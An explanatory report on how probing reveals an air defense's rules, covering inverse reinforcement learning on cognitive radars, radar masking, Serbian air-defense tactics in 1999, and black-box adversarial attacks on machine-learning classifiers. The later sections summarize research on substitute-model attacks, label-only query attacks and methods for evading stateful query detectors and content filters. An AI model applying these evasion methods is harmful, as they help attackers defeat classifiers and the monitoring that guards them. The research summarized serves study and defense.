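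The radar's budget is also uncertain. The observer doesn't need to know its size, because Afriat's inequalities compare costs only with the cost of the response that the radar chose, but he does need to know what the radar is trading off. Suppose the radar that gave the inconsistent responses was actually limited by total time, with $\beta(1) + \beta(2) \le 0.6$ at both probes. Then $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$ both use the full amount, and a radar that scored them equally could choose either, so the same data would pass the test. The radar must also be working at its limit. A radar tracking a single drone may have capacity to spare, while one that is also following an airliner the observer hasn't noticed may have less capacity than he thinks.

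Krishnamurthy and colleagues also offer a version of the test in which the radar makes as little effort as it can while keeping its tracking error below a ceiling. This describes some radars more naturally, and their simulated radar passed after 50 probes. But to run this version, the observer has to know how the enemy's tracker turns maneuvers and waveforms into tracking error.

Measuring the response may be the hardest part. A receiver on the drone can time how long a beam stays on it, but it cannot read a waveform's precision directly from the signal. The observer can measure a pulse's length, and for a simple pulse with a bell-shaped profile, doubling the length doubles the error in distance and halves the error in speed, all else being equal. But both errors also depend on how far the echo stands out from the noise in the radar's receiver, which Poteat's group could not measure by listening.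 A constant mistake about the receiver would do no harm because it would scale every response equally. However, a drone's echo changes as the drone turns, so the maneuvers used as the probe can also distort the measured response.

*Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) estimates how much precision an observer loses by seeing a radar's actions instead of its measurements. In a simple model, the observer estimates how strongly the radar's measurements respond to a target's real position. The lowest possible variance of that estimate is 22 to 73 times as high for an observer who sees only noisy actions as for one who has the radar's own measurements. In a related model, where the observer's estimates also feed back to the radar, any noise in the observed actions slows learning so much that halving the variance takes eight times as many observations instead of twice as many.

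In a real encounter, there are also errors in both the radar's measurements of the drone's maneuvers and the drone owner's measurements of the radar's response. Krishnamurthy and colleagues have a test for either kind of error alone but write that they could not analyze the two together. They also assume that the radar always gives its best response. A radar whose designers expected such probing could deliberately give a worse one, and *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) describes a radar that does this.

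None of these papers reports a test on a real military radar. The US Air Force's research office funded the 2020 work. Krishnamurthy wrote that a colleague at the Air Force Research Laboratory would provide a test bed to emulate radar waveforms in a realistic environment, but he gave no results from it. An emulated radar would at least let researchers compare the utility they inferred with the rule they had programmed, which an observer of an enemy radar cannot do.

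## How a defender limits what a probe learns

A defender cannot stop an enemy from sending a drone toward him, but he can partly control what the enemy records. His crews can stay silent, move after firing, respond with a cheap weapon instead of an expensive one, or transmit misleading signals. Any of these can weaken the defense, and crews that never react cannot stop a real attack.

If a battery ignores nine out of ten approaches, chosen at random, an observer who wants 96 reactions to study must make about 960 flights, but the battery also lets nine out of ten real attackers through. The crew will do better to react only to aircraft heading for something valuable, though an observer could eventually work out from the pattern which places are valuable.

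### Serbian radars in 1999

When NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999, its airmen had the Gulf War in mind. In the first four hours of that war, the coalition recorded nearly 100 transmissions from Iraqi radars. In the first 24 hours, it fired more than 500 HARMs, American missiles that home on radars. By the sixth day, transmissions from Iraqi air defenses had fallen by 95 percent, according to the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth.

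Serbian crews denied NATO the same opportunity. Before the first strikes, they reportedly moved SA-3 and SA-6 batteries out of nearly all their known bases, and they mostly kept the radars off, occasionally switching one on for 20 seconds. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers only about 12 kilometers in that time, so one fired from farther away had to finish its flight without a signal to home on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses*, a HARM would then keep flying toward the radar's last known location.

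Twenty seconds is plenty of time for several receivers to locate a radar by comparing when its pulses arrive. Keeping transmissions that short therefore did more to protect crews from missiles in flight than to hide the crews' positions.

Short radar emissions also left little time for aiming, far less than the 75 seconds an SA-2 crew in Vietnam needed to prepare a launch. A Serbian crew with 20 seconds of radar time had to know in advance where to point the radar, and Lambeth mentions that a radar elsewhere could send warnings to batteries by land line. According to the US Air Force Materiel Command, Serbian battalion commanders also had the authority to fire at targets of opportunity, which helped them operate while dispersed.

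NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs during the 78-day air campaign, but in its final week NATO spokesmen could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. Serbian forces were still launching missiles on the last day, according to Air Power Australia.

However, Serbian crews reportedly brought down only one F-117 and one F-16 with more than 800 missiles, including 477 SA-6s and 124 shoulder-fired missiles. The US Defense Department counted nearly 700 launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. Crews fired most of the missiles from fixed sites without radar guidance. NATO eventually concluded that as many as a third of all launches were guided. At that rate, the Serbs used roughly 120 to 130 guided missiles for each aircraft they shot down.

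ALSSA, a US military center that writes tactical guides, warns aircrews not to assume that a radar is dead because it has stopped transmitting. But it adds that a weapon that needs its radar is partly suppressed while the radar is off, so an attacker can count a silent radar as a partial success. General Michael Short, who commanded NATO's air campaign, said his side realized that the Serbs "were going to try to survive."

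The surviving batteries forced NATO to keep aircraft on suppression missions long after planners had expected to use them for other tasks. They also forced U-2s and radar surveillance planes to stay out of missile range, in worse positions for observing the ground.

The batteries survived partly by staying silent, but mountains also hid some of the defenses, and slow approval for attacks let others escape. NATO's governments never allowed strikes on the most troublesome early-warning radars, in Montenegro, so the Serbs usually knew when a raid was coming. When NATO jammed the early-warning radars, crews sometimes had to turn on their fire-control radars, which exposed them to HARMs. According to Mönch, a defense publisher, the HARM's shortcomings in Kosovo and Iraq later influenced the design of a successor, the AARGM, which can also attack targets that are not radars.

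### Moving after an engagement

A battery that transmits or fires may reveal its position to an observer, and that information stays useful until the battery moves. On the fourth night of the 1999 campaign, when an SA-3 shot down the F-117, American listeners reportedly could not keep track of the three or four batteries that threatened it because the batteries kept moving.

Moving does not save a radar from a missile already on its way, since a HARM arrives before the crew can drive off. It protects against the next attack. The price is time, because a battery can't fire while its crew is packing up, driving or setting up again. If it spends a time $t_s$ ready at each site and $t_m$ on each move, the share of the time it can fight is

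$$\frac{t_s}{t_s + t_m}$$

A battery that stays in place for two hours and takes one hour to move is ready two-thirds of the time, so a commander needs three such batteries to keep two ready on average. A battery that moves after every engagement may also miss the rest of a raid. A crew that leaves its land lines behind may have to use radio, which gives a listener more to intercept.

Moving also works poorly against an attacker who can watch continuously. In late June 1982, Israeli drones followed the newly arrived Syrian batteries until the batteries came into the open.

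### Cheap weapons and quiet sensors

A gun crew that aims by eye gives away its position when it fires, but reveals nothing about the radar of a missile battery farther back. If the gun can shoot down an incoming drone, the battery can keep its radar off. Serbian guns and shoulder-fired missiles, most of which needed no radar, were the main reason NATO fighters stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the 1999 campaign. Ukraine uses machine-gun teams and interceptor drones to save its expensive missiles.

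But guns have a short reach. If a machine gun can hit a drone up to one kilometer away, a single line across a corridor 65 kilometers wide needs about 33 guns, even if every drone flies just above the trees. A propeller drone flying at 50 meters per second stays within reach of one gun for at most 40 seconds, and a jet drone three times as fast for about 13. Interceptor drones can climb above the guns' reach, but their pilots may need a radar to find the target. An observer could record that radar's signals, though losing a small radar would matter much less than losing a missile battery's.

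A camera or telescope can replace the radar when the sky is clear. Serbian crews used optical tracking, which gave NATO's missiles no signal to home on. Observers who report aircraft by telephone can also take the radar's place. Lambeth has no doubt that observers in Italy reported the F-117's takeoff from Aviano Air Base, and he suggests that Serbian operators combined brief detections from scattered radars to tell a battery when to fire. The US Air Force never published its own explanation, so the details remain uncertain.

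Microphones can pick up a drone through cloud, and Ukraine has installed large numbers of them to listen for Shaheds. But sound takes about nine seconds to travel three kilometers, and a propeller drone moves about 450 meters in that time. Passive radar picks up the echoes of radio or television broadcasts. It emits no signal for an attacker to intercept, but it depends on transmitters that someone else controls and an attacker may destroy.

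A single camera or microphone usually gives only a direction, so the defender needs several, and a way to combine their measurements, to locate a target. The defender may still need a fire-control radar to engage it. An observer who sees a missile launch will also know that something detected the target.

### Dummy emitters and wartime reserve modes

A dummy emitter imitates a radar's frequency, pulse width and pulse rate. An observer who mistakes it for a real radar maps a battery where there is none, and an attacker may waste a missile on it.

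The dummy can be much weaker than the radar, because most listeners are outside the radar's main beam and receive only what leaks out to the side. If a one-megawatt radar's antenna concentrates its power a thousandfold in the main beam, and the leakage is a thousandth as strong as the beam, a 10-kilowatt transmitter can match the leakage with an antenna that concentrates its power a hundredfold. But a listener swept by the real radar's main beam receives a strong burst at regular intervals, and a patient listener will become suspicious if the dummy never produces one. The dummy also needs a believable pattern of use, because a radar that is part of a battery does not transmit all day without ever accompanying a launch.

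North Vietnamese crews used a simpler version of this trick when they sent false launch signals to the Wild Weasels. This required little equipment, but a battery that sent the signal from its own radar still revealed its position.

A radar's wartime reserve modes might use frequencies or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in peacetime. A pilot's warning receiver identifies a radar by comparing its signal with a library of known signals, so it may misidentify an unfamiliar one or give no warning. Jammers may not cover the radar's new frequency either.

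Governments don't publicize the modes they hold in reserve, but North Vietnam's switch to a higher radar band in 1972 suggests how such modes could work. The Americans responded with another jammer. A new mode is most valuable at first, and every use gives the enemy a better recording of its signal.

The British faced a similar choice in the Second World War with chaff, a radar countermeasure. They had it ready in 1942 but held it back, largely because they feared that Germany would copy it. Germany had developed chaff too and held it back for the same reason. British bomber crews flew without it for more than a year, until they bombed Hamburg in July 1943.

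A radar mode that crews never use in the open is also hard to test and practice. Crews can use simulators or shielded rooms, but these may not reproduce bad weather, interference from neighboring radars or a badly adjusted antenna, so the defender may not discover faults in its best mode until a war starts.

### Random and deliberate errors

A defender can also react in ways that reveal little about his rules, most simply by adding randomness. If a battery commander varies the delay before each launch with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, an observer learns little about his usual delay from one launch. But the error in the observer's average shrinks with the square root of the number of launches observed, so after 100 launches it is only two seconds. The added delays also give real attackers some extra time.

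A cognitive radar could choose its errors more carefully. If it always gives its best response, its real utility function always passes an observer's test based on Afriat's theorem. Krishnamurthy describes how the radar can give slightly worse responses so that its real utility only just passes. He calls the distance from failure the margin, $M$. The larger a utility's margin, the better it appears to explain the data, so a small margin makes the real utility look like a poor candidate among the many that fit.

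The radar looks for responses $\tilde\beta_k$ that lose as little utility as possible compared with its best responses $\beta_k$, while reducing the margin by a chosen fraction $\eta$:

$$\min_{\tilde\beta_1,\dots,\tilde\beta_N}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[U(\beta_k) - U(\tilde\beta_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\tilde\beta) \le (1-\eta)\,M(\beta)$$

The defender must also stay within its budget at every probe. At $\eta = 0$ it hides nothing, and at $\eta = 1$ its real utility is on the edge of failing.

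Suppose the radar maximizes the product of its two precisions and meets the probes $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. Its best responses are $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.5)$, which both score 0.125. At the first probe, the second response would have used $0.25 + 2\times0.5 = 1.25$, which is 0.25 over the budget of 1. This excess can serve as a simple measure of the margin. The radar can halve it by answering $(0.417, 0.292)$ and then $(0.292, 0.417)$, which lowers its score by about 3 percent. To remove the excess completely, it must answer $(1/3, 1/3)$ both times, which lowers the score by 11 percent, about four times as much.

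In that last case the radar no longer adapts to the probes, so the observer can't tell which precision the radar would favor if one became easier to achieve.

### What the simulations gave up

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, simulated a radar responding to 50 random probes with four components each. They conclude that the radar can largely hide its strategy by giving up a little performance. They plot this tradeoff but give no percentage for the loss. The loss rose with $\eta$ and depended heavily on what the radar was maximizing. For the same $\eta$, a radar that maximized the sum of its squared precisions had to change its responses only about a tenth as much as one that maximized the sum of the square roots of its precisions.

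*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same three researchers, considers an observer who already knows the radar's utility and wants to find its resource limits. The radar hides these limits by exceeding them, for instance by using more resources for transmission than its budget allows. In a simulation of 100 probes, the radar had to exceed its limits by more as $\eta$ rose. A real radar can do this only if the limit is a rule rather than the maximum its hardware can produce.

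Pattanayak and colleagues also simulated an observer who measures the radar's responses with errors. As the radar put more weight on hiding, it lost more performance and its real utility became more likely to fail the observer's test. But the radar itself passes if any utility fits its responses, so it will fail less often than its real utility does. Pattanayak and colleagues note that with unlimited weight on hiding, the radar's response becomes constant. Like a radar on a fixed schedule, it might then still pass as cognitive, but the observer would learn little about its real utility.

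The radar also needs a lot of information. It chooses all 50 responses together, after receiving all 50 probes, whereas a real radar has to answer the first drone before it sees the next. The method requires knowledge of how the observer analyzes the data, and it assumes that the observer does not suspect masking. All the experiments in these papers were simulations, with no tests on a real radar.

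Even if masking works, an observer can learn to predict the masked responses, and if the radar behaves the same way in combat, his predictions may be good enough. Masking misleads him most if the radar stops masking when a real attack begins, much as a crew might switch to a wartime reserve mode. But then the radar or its crew must tell an attack from a probe, which is often the hardest thing to know.

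### What the defender learns from a probe

The defender can also learn from a probe. Radars can measure a decoy's speed, height and echo, receivers can pick up its radio link, and engineers can examine the wreckage. North Vietnamese operators learned to recognize the Lightning Bug decoys by observing them.

An attacker may reveal even more by repeating himself. F-117s from Aviano had flown roughly the same routes for four nights when the Serbs shot one down. Serbian crews could have used the earlier flights to decide where to point low-frequency radars, which have the best chance of detecting a stealth aircraft. Lambeth cites an American squadron commander who saw a similar effect in ordinary missions, with Serbian missile operators improving at about the same rate as his own pilots.

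The US Navy has described learning from attacks in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in late 2023. By January 2025 they had attacked American warships 170 times, according to Defense One (2025). In Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024), Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that tactics instructors were studying recordings from the destroyer Carney and other ships to examine the attackers' flight profiles and how crews should tune their radars.

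The ships sent their data to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which writes the surface fleet's tactics. The commander of the destroyer Mason sent about five terabytes (USNI News, *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders*, 2024). By February 2024, crews preparing to deploy were already training with the center's recommendations (C4ISRNET, *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks*, 2024). By late March, the Navy and Lockheed Martin had studied every shootdown since the previous October and installed new software on destroyers (Navy Times, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, 2024).

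Changes to settings and tactics were faster. In August 2024, McLane said the Navy was sharing what it learned within days, whereas getting data off a ship might once have taken 55 days, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education*. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, told Defense One that the crew of the destroyer Stockdale used analysis from a local headquarters to adjust the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it went into danger.

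Frequent changes to a radar's settings make an attacker's measurements go out of date. If he gets one clear reaction a day, he needs 96 days to estimate the probability of a response to within 0.1. If the crew changes its settings every month, he has only about 30 comparable reactions and an error of about 0.18. Measurements of the radar's horizon and its missiles' range last longer, because new settings change neither.

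The officers did not say how much the changes improved detection. An attacker can also mislead a defender by sending decoys that differ from the weapons he plans to use. These accounts contain no evidence that the Houthis were trying to measure the radars, but the Navy would have collected the same kind of data from a deliberate probe. The data was expensive to collect. American ships fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months, including 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles and 160 shells from their main guns, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. The crews also had to keep their radars on to defend the ships, so anyone listening nearby could have recorded the signals too.

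## What queries buy an attacker of a machine-learning model

If an air defense uses a classifier to separate drones from birds, every reaction to a probe also reveals something about the classifier's decision boundary. Researchers have measured how much an attacker can learn this way, mostly on image classifiers that anyone can query over the internet for a fraction of a cent per query. The attacker can use the queries to train a substitute model and attack that, or search for the boundary directly.

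### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a substitute from labels alone. The attacker collects a small set of typical inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits, sends them to the target model and records the labels it returns. They train their own model on these pairs and use its gradient to make new inputs:

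$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_y}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $F_y$ is the substitute's score for the label $y$ that the target gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The attacker sends the new inputs to the target, adds them and their labels to the training set, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the set, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

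The attacker then uses the substitute for a transfer attack on the target. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries, the substitute learned nothing useful, so an attacker has to know what normal inputs look like.

The researchers tested the method on digit classifiers they had trained through online services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. MetaMind's classifier was about 95 percent accurate, and their best substitute for it was only 81 percent accurate. Even so, MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24 percent of the images they altered using the substitute. After 800 queries each, the rates were 96.19 percent for Amazon's classifier and 88.94 percent for Google's. The changes were large, up to 30 percent of the range from black to white at every pixel, although people could still read the digits. The researchers had uploaded the training data themselves, so they knew the data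 but not the models' design. When they instead began training the substitute with digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, MetaMind's classifier still misread 78.72 percent of the altered images.

Training the target on altered images can stop this attack. When the researchers trained their own digit classifier on images with changes as large as the attack's, only 1.31 percent of the images made with the substitute fooled it. Hiding the target's gradient does not stop the attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradient.

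Building a substitute is a rough form of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by collecting its outputs. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that some use queries both ways, starting with a substitute and then refining the attack on the target. They suggested that better extraction methods could strengthen such attacks but left this to future research. Researchers disagree about how closely the substitute must match the target. Papernot's group found that the substitute's design made little difference for digit classifiers, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write that attacks guided by a substitute become much less effective when the two models differ in design or handle different kinds of data.

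### Why labels teach less than scores

Suppose a classifier is 93 percent confident that an object is a drone, and 91 percent confident after the drone slows down. An attacker who sees the scores learns that slowing down lowered the classifier's confidence, while one who sees only the label gets "drone" both times and learns only that slowing down didn't change the label.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the difference. They wanted a classifier to give each photograph a particular wrong label, chosen at random, without changing any pixel by more than 5 percent of its range. When the classifier returned scores, they estimated its gradient by nudging the image in $n$ random directions $u_i$, once forward and once backward:

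$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

$P$ is the score for the wrong label, and $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge. Directions that raise the score most get the most weight in the sum, so $g$ points roughly toward the wrong label. The attacker moves the image slightly in that direction and repeats.

With labels alone, every difference in the sum would usually be zero. The researchers instead started with a picture of, say, a dog and gradually blended in the picture they wanted to disguise, while keeping the label "dog." To measure how secure the label was at each stage, they added random noise to the image many times and used the share of noisy copies still labeled "dog" in place of the score.

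This replacement takes many queries. As with the Palladium ghosts, estimating a share near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 trials. Narrowing that to two points takes 25 times as many, or about 2,400. A classifier that returns scores gives a comparable number in one query.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
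| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack needed more than 200 times as many queries as the attack that used scores. One commercial service charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so the 2.7 million queries for a single image would have cost about $6,500.

### Query counts since 2018

Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a standard photograph classifier, their attack succeeded on 66 percent of images within 100 queries and 97.5 percent within 1,000, again changing no pixel by more than 5 percent. The attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries against four commercial image-labeling services, including Google's and Baidu's.

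These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because Liu's attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, which is much easier than producing a chosen one. The same tests included older attacks with the same goal, such as the widely used HopSkipJump, which succeeded on 20.5 percent of images within 1,000 queries. The best competing attack succeeded on 49.5 percent within 100 queries.

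Much of the improvement comes from a better first guess. Older attacks usually start in a random direction, while Liu's group uses the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image to choose a pattern that is likely to affect the classifier. Choosing this pattern takes no queries.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still call the number of queries a major obstacle to the practical use of label-only attacks, although they report that their own method needs fewer queries than 13 earlier methods. Their goal partly explains the difference from Liu's work, since they look for the smallest total change that fools the model, while Liu's attack can stop at any change within a fixed limit.

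### Thousands of pixels or a few physical quantities

The number of inputs an attacker can adjust has a large effect on the number of queries. If a decision boundary is flat, $d$ well-chosen points on it are enough to fix its position in $d$ dimensions. Finding each point by repeated halving takes about five yes-or-no answers, as in the Palladium example. The attacker therefore needs about $5d$ queries:

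- 20 for a drone whose owner can vary its speed, height, course and echo size
- 3,920 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels
- 750,000 for a color photograph with about 150,000 pixel values

Real boundaries curve and answers are sometimes wrong, so these are minimum figures for a complete map. But an attacker can often succeed with much less. Neighboring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways, so Liu's group changes them in blocks, which reduces the 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. They also cite earlier work in which attackers fooled the classifier more than 70 percent of the time after finding the right direction of change for only the most important 20 to 30 percent of pixels.

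An air-defense classifier may use hundreds of measurements, but most of them will depend on the few things the drone's owner can change. That makes the search short, but it also limits what the owner can do with the result. In a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight $w_i$ and adds the products, changing every input by a small amount $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

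Changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in a classifier's output when they are spread across 150,000 pixels. If the classifier uses only four physical quantities, the drone's owner may have to make a change that matters in flight, such as halving its speed. Papernot's group saw signs of this effect in images. Small changes per pixel transferred better to a traffic-sign classifier with 3,072 inputs than to the digit classifiers with 784, and the group thought the larger number of inputs was the likely reason.

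### Queries that raise an alarm

Most of these studies count every query equally, but a website that blocks indecent images may ignore a thousand harmless uploads and close an account after a few indecent ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore give an attack's cost as

$$Q_{total}\,c_0 + Q_{flagged}\,c_{flagged}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{flagged}$ the much larger extra cost of one that the classifier marks as bad. They found that at least half the queries in existing label-only attacks fell into the second group. One of the most efficient attacks, RayS, needed only 328 queries on a typical image, but 244 of them would have raised an alarm.

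Their remedy resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there are only a few eggs to break. Suppose an attacker wants to find the boundary between a harmless image and a bad one to within one part in 10,000. Repeatedly halving the range takes 14 queries, about seven of them bad. Moving one step at a time from the harmless image may take 10,000 queries, but only the last is bad. A compromise is to take up to 100 large steps, stop at the first bad query, then go back and cover the last large step in 100 small ones. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them bad. In the Palladium example, raising the ghost's size one decibel at a time had the same advantage, because the Soviets would have reported only one ghost.

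With this kind of search, a version of RayS cut alarms by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless queries. Against a commercial filter for indecent images, it needed 79 flagged queries where the original needed 172, although the changes to the images were noticeable. A stealthier version of HopSkipJump did worse, cutting alarms by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while making 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless queries. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such a trade worthwhile only if an alarm is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. Even 79 alarms would be far too many for an attacker who loses an account or a drone each time.

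Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that research on attacks routinely ignores this problem by assuming that attackers can make unlimited queries without anyone noticing. They examined a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. It relied on a doctor or nurse knowing tens of thousands of other people's record requests, when a doctor who worked every day would see about 140 a week. The intruder would also have had to flood a security program with queries that normally only the hospital's technical staff would use. They conclude that a defender who watches the whole system can often stop an attack while the attacker is still collecting information.

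### Looking for suspicious sequences

An attacker searching for a boundary sends many nearly identical inputs, so a defender can look for those. An early defense compared each query with others from the same account and banned the account when they were too similar. Attackers could get around it by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares queries from all users, and it stopped every attack in its developers' tests. It rounds off an image's pixel values, turns segments of the image into short digital fingerprints and rejects the query if too many fingerprints match those of an earlier one.

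In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) overcame defenses that reject similar queries by learning from the rejections. Their attacker first sends pairs of images that differ by various amounts and notes which ones the system rejects. The rejections reveal how far apart two queries must be to count as different, much as an SA-2 crew revealed information about its radar by switching it on. The attacker then spaces the queries in the real search accordingly, and replaces any that the system still rejects with another random one. Against Blacklight and three similar defenses, the success rate of the best attacks rose from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

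*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a second check. Similar inputs can be innocent, since a security camera can send thousands of nearly identical frames. But an attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the classifier's scores should follow a pattern over time that ordinary frames lack. The system first looks for similar queries, using a random element that the attacker cannot see, and then looks for this pattern. It detected up to 100 percent of attack sequences, with false alarms on at most 6 percent of innocent ones, and withstood the 2023 attack. The best earlier system in the comparison detected 97 percent but had false alarms on 42 percent.

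A 6 percent false alarm rate is still high when attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the system will raise about 60 false alarms for every attack. When Liu's group added random noise to its queries, Blacklight detected none of its attacks. An attack that finishes in 20 queries also leaves the defender little time to recognize a pattern.

### Tests on commercial cars

An online classifier receives exactly the pixels that an attacker sends, but a physical product takes its own images with a camera, from changing distances and angles, and may combine many of them before it acts. Cars that recognize traffic signs are a useful test because researchers can buy or rent them, while the manufacturers keep the software secret.

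*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving. A broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found that such results seldom carried over to other cars. The researchers tried three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. Each attack used stickers to stop the car from recognizing a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour sign. They designed the stickers on two public machine-learning models without querying the cars, so these were transfer attacks.

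The researchers drove each car past the signs three times for every combination of attack, public model and sign that the car could read. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for the same attacks transferred between laboratory models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, whose speed-limit reader was unaffected. The test was small, so its rates depend heavily on which cars the researchers chose. They also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code.

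Wang's group found a likely reason for some of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work whenever the car might recognize it. If they work with probability $p$ at each of $m$ independent moments, they hide the sign throughout with probability $p^m$. Stickers that work 90 percent of the time would succeed over 20 moments only 12 percent of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one mistake is enough. A fake sign that works only 10 percent of the time would succeed at least once in 20 moments 88 percent of the time. Successive camera images are alike, so the moments aren't independent, and the real difference between hiding a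 sign and faking one is probably smaller.

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90 percent succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time, even for an attacker who knew the recognition model completely. The attacker also needed to know what the rest of the car did with the model's output. But memory cannot explain every failure. All six attacks on the fourth car failed even though it did not remember stop signs, and both successful attacks were on a car that did remember them.

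Nobody in this test used a car's reactions to improve the stickers. Someone who rented the same model of car could print a new sticker after each failure, but the dashboard would show only whether the car had recognized the sign, so this would be a label-only search. At two minutes per drive past the sign, 100 queries would take more than three hours and 1,000 would take about 33 hours, not counting printing time.

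## Whether probing gives query access to a fielded AI system

Probing an air defense can give query access to a machine-learning model only if the defense uses one. Much of the automation in air defense needs no machine learning. A computer can combine tracks from several radars, rank them by speed and distance, and assign each one to a battery using rules that engineers wrote. Probing can reveal those rules too, but the published research on queries is about models that learned from data.

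### Where air defenses use machine learning

The best evidence comes from Ukraine's machine-gun turrets. On 5 October 2026, the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that AI-equipped turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the new Geran-5. "Machine vision is used in the shooting down," he said, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. Ukraine had installed 12 of the turrets, and AFP journalists had seen some in Kyiv, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. Ihnat said that the turrets have a range of a little over one kilometer and need favorable conditions and a suitable angle of approach. Fighter aircraft were still the main defense against the jet-powered drones.

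Reports differ on whether an operator must approve firing. In May, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described a turret that finds a drone, tracks it and calculates its path before the operator presses a button to confirm. More than ten units were using it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones*. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* reports that the October turrets can open fire without direct intervention by an operator. ITC.ua's *Hunter of Shahed* says one model, the Sky Sentinel, needs human authorization. *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret*, from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government fundraising outlet, credits the Sky Sentinel with shooting down the jet drones, so Babel and ITC.ua may be giving conflicting accounts of the same turret.

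None of these reports describes the model, its training images or its error rate. The shootdowns show that the turrets work at least some of the time, but not how much machine learning contributes. According to ITC.ua, crews connect the Sky Sentinel to a radar, and calculating where a bullet will meet a drone is ordinary ballistics. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors and AI software that costs $150,000 a unit, has a short range and performs worse in bad weather.

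The evidence for interceptor drones is weaker. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026) reports that Ukrainian developers have automated 95 percent of an interception, including detecting and tracking the target, and have tested the system in combat near Kharkiv. The page is a machine-written summary in an incident database and doesn't explain how the 95 percent was measured.

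Ukraine's microphone networks also use AI to detect and track low-flying drones, according to NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026). One of them, Sky Fortress, has about 14,000 sensors. The document mentions reports that Ukraine once intercepted 80 of 84 drones this way, but that result also depends on how well the crews shot, so it doesn't measure how well the software recognizes a drone.

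News reports on India's Akashteer, which links army radars, guns and command posts, show that a system can be called AI-driven without clear evidence. After the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, ThePrint called it "fully artificial intelligence-driven." The Statesman's *BEL dubs Akashteer as hell for Pakistan’s air adventures* also called it AI-driven, but the post it quotes from the manufacturer, Bharat Electronics, does not mention AI. Janes describes the contract as being for an "Automated Air Defence Control and Reporting System."

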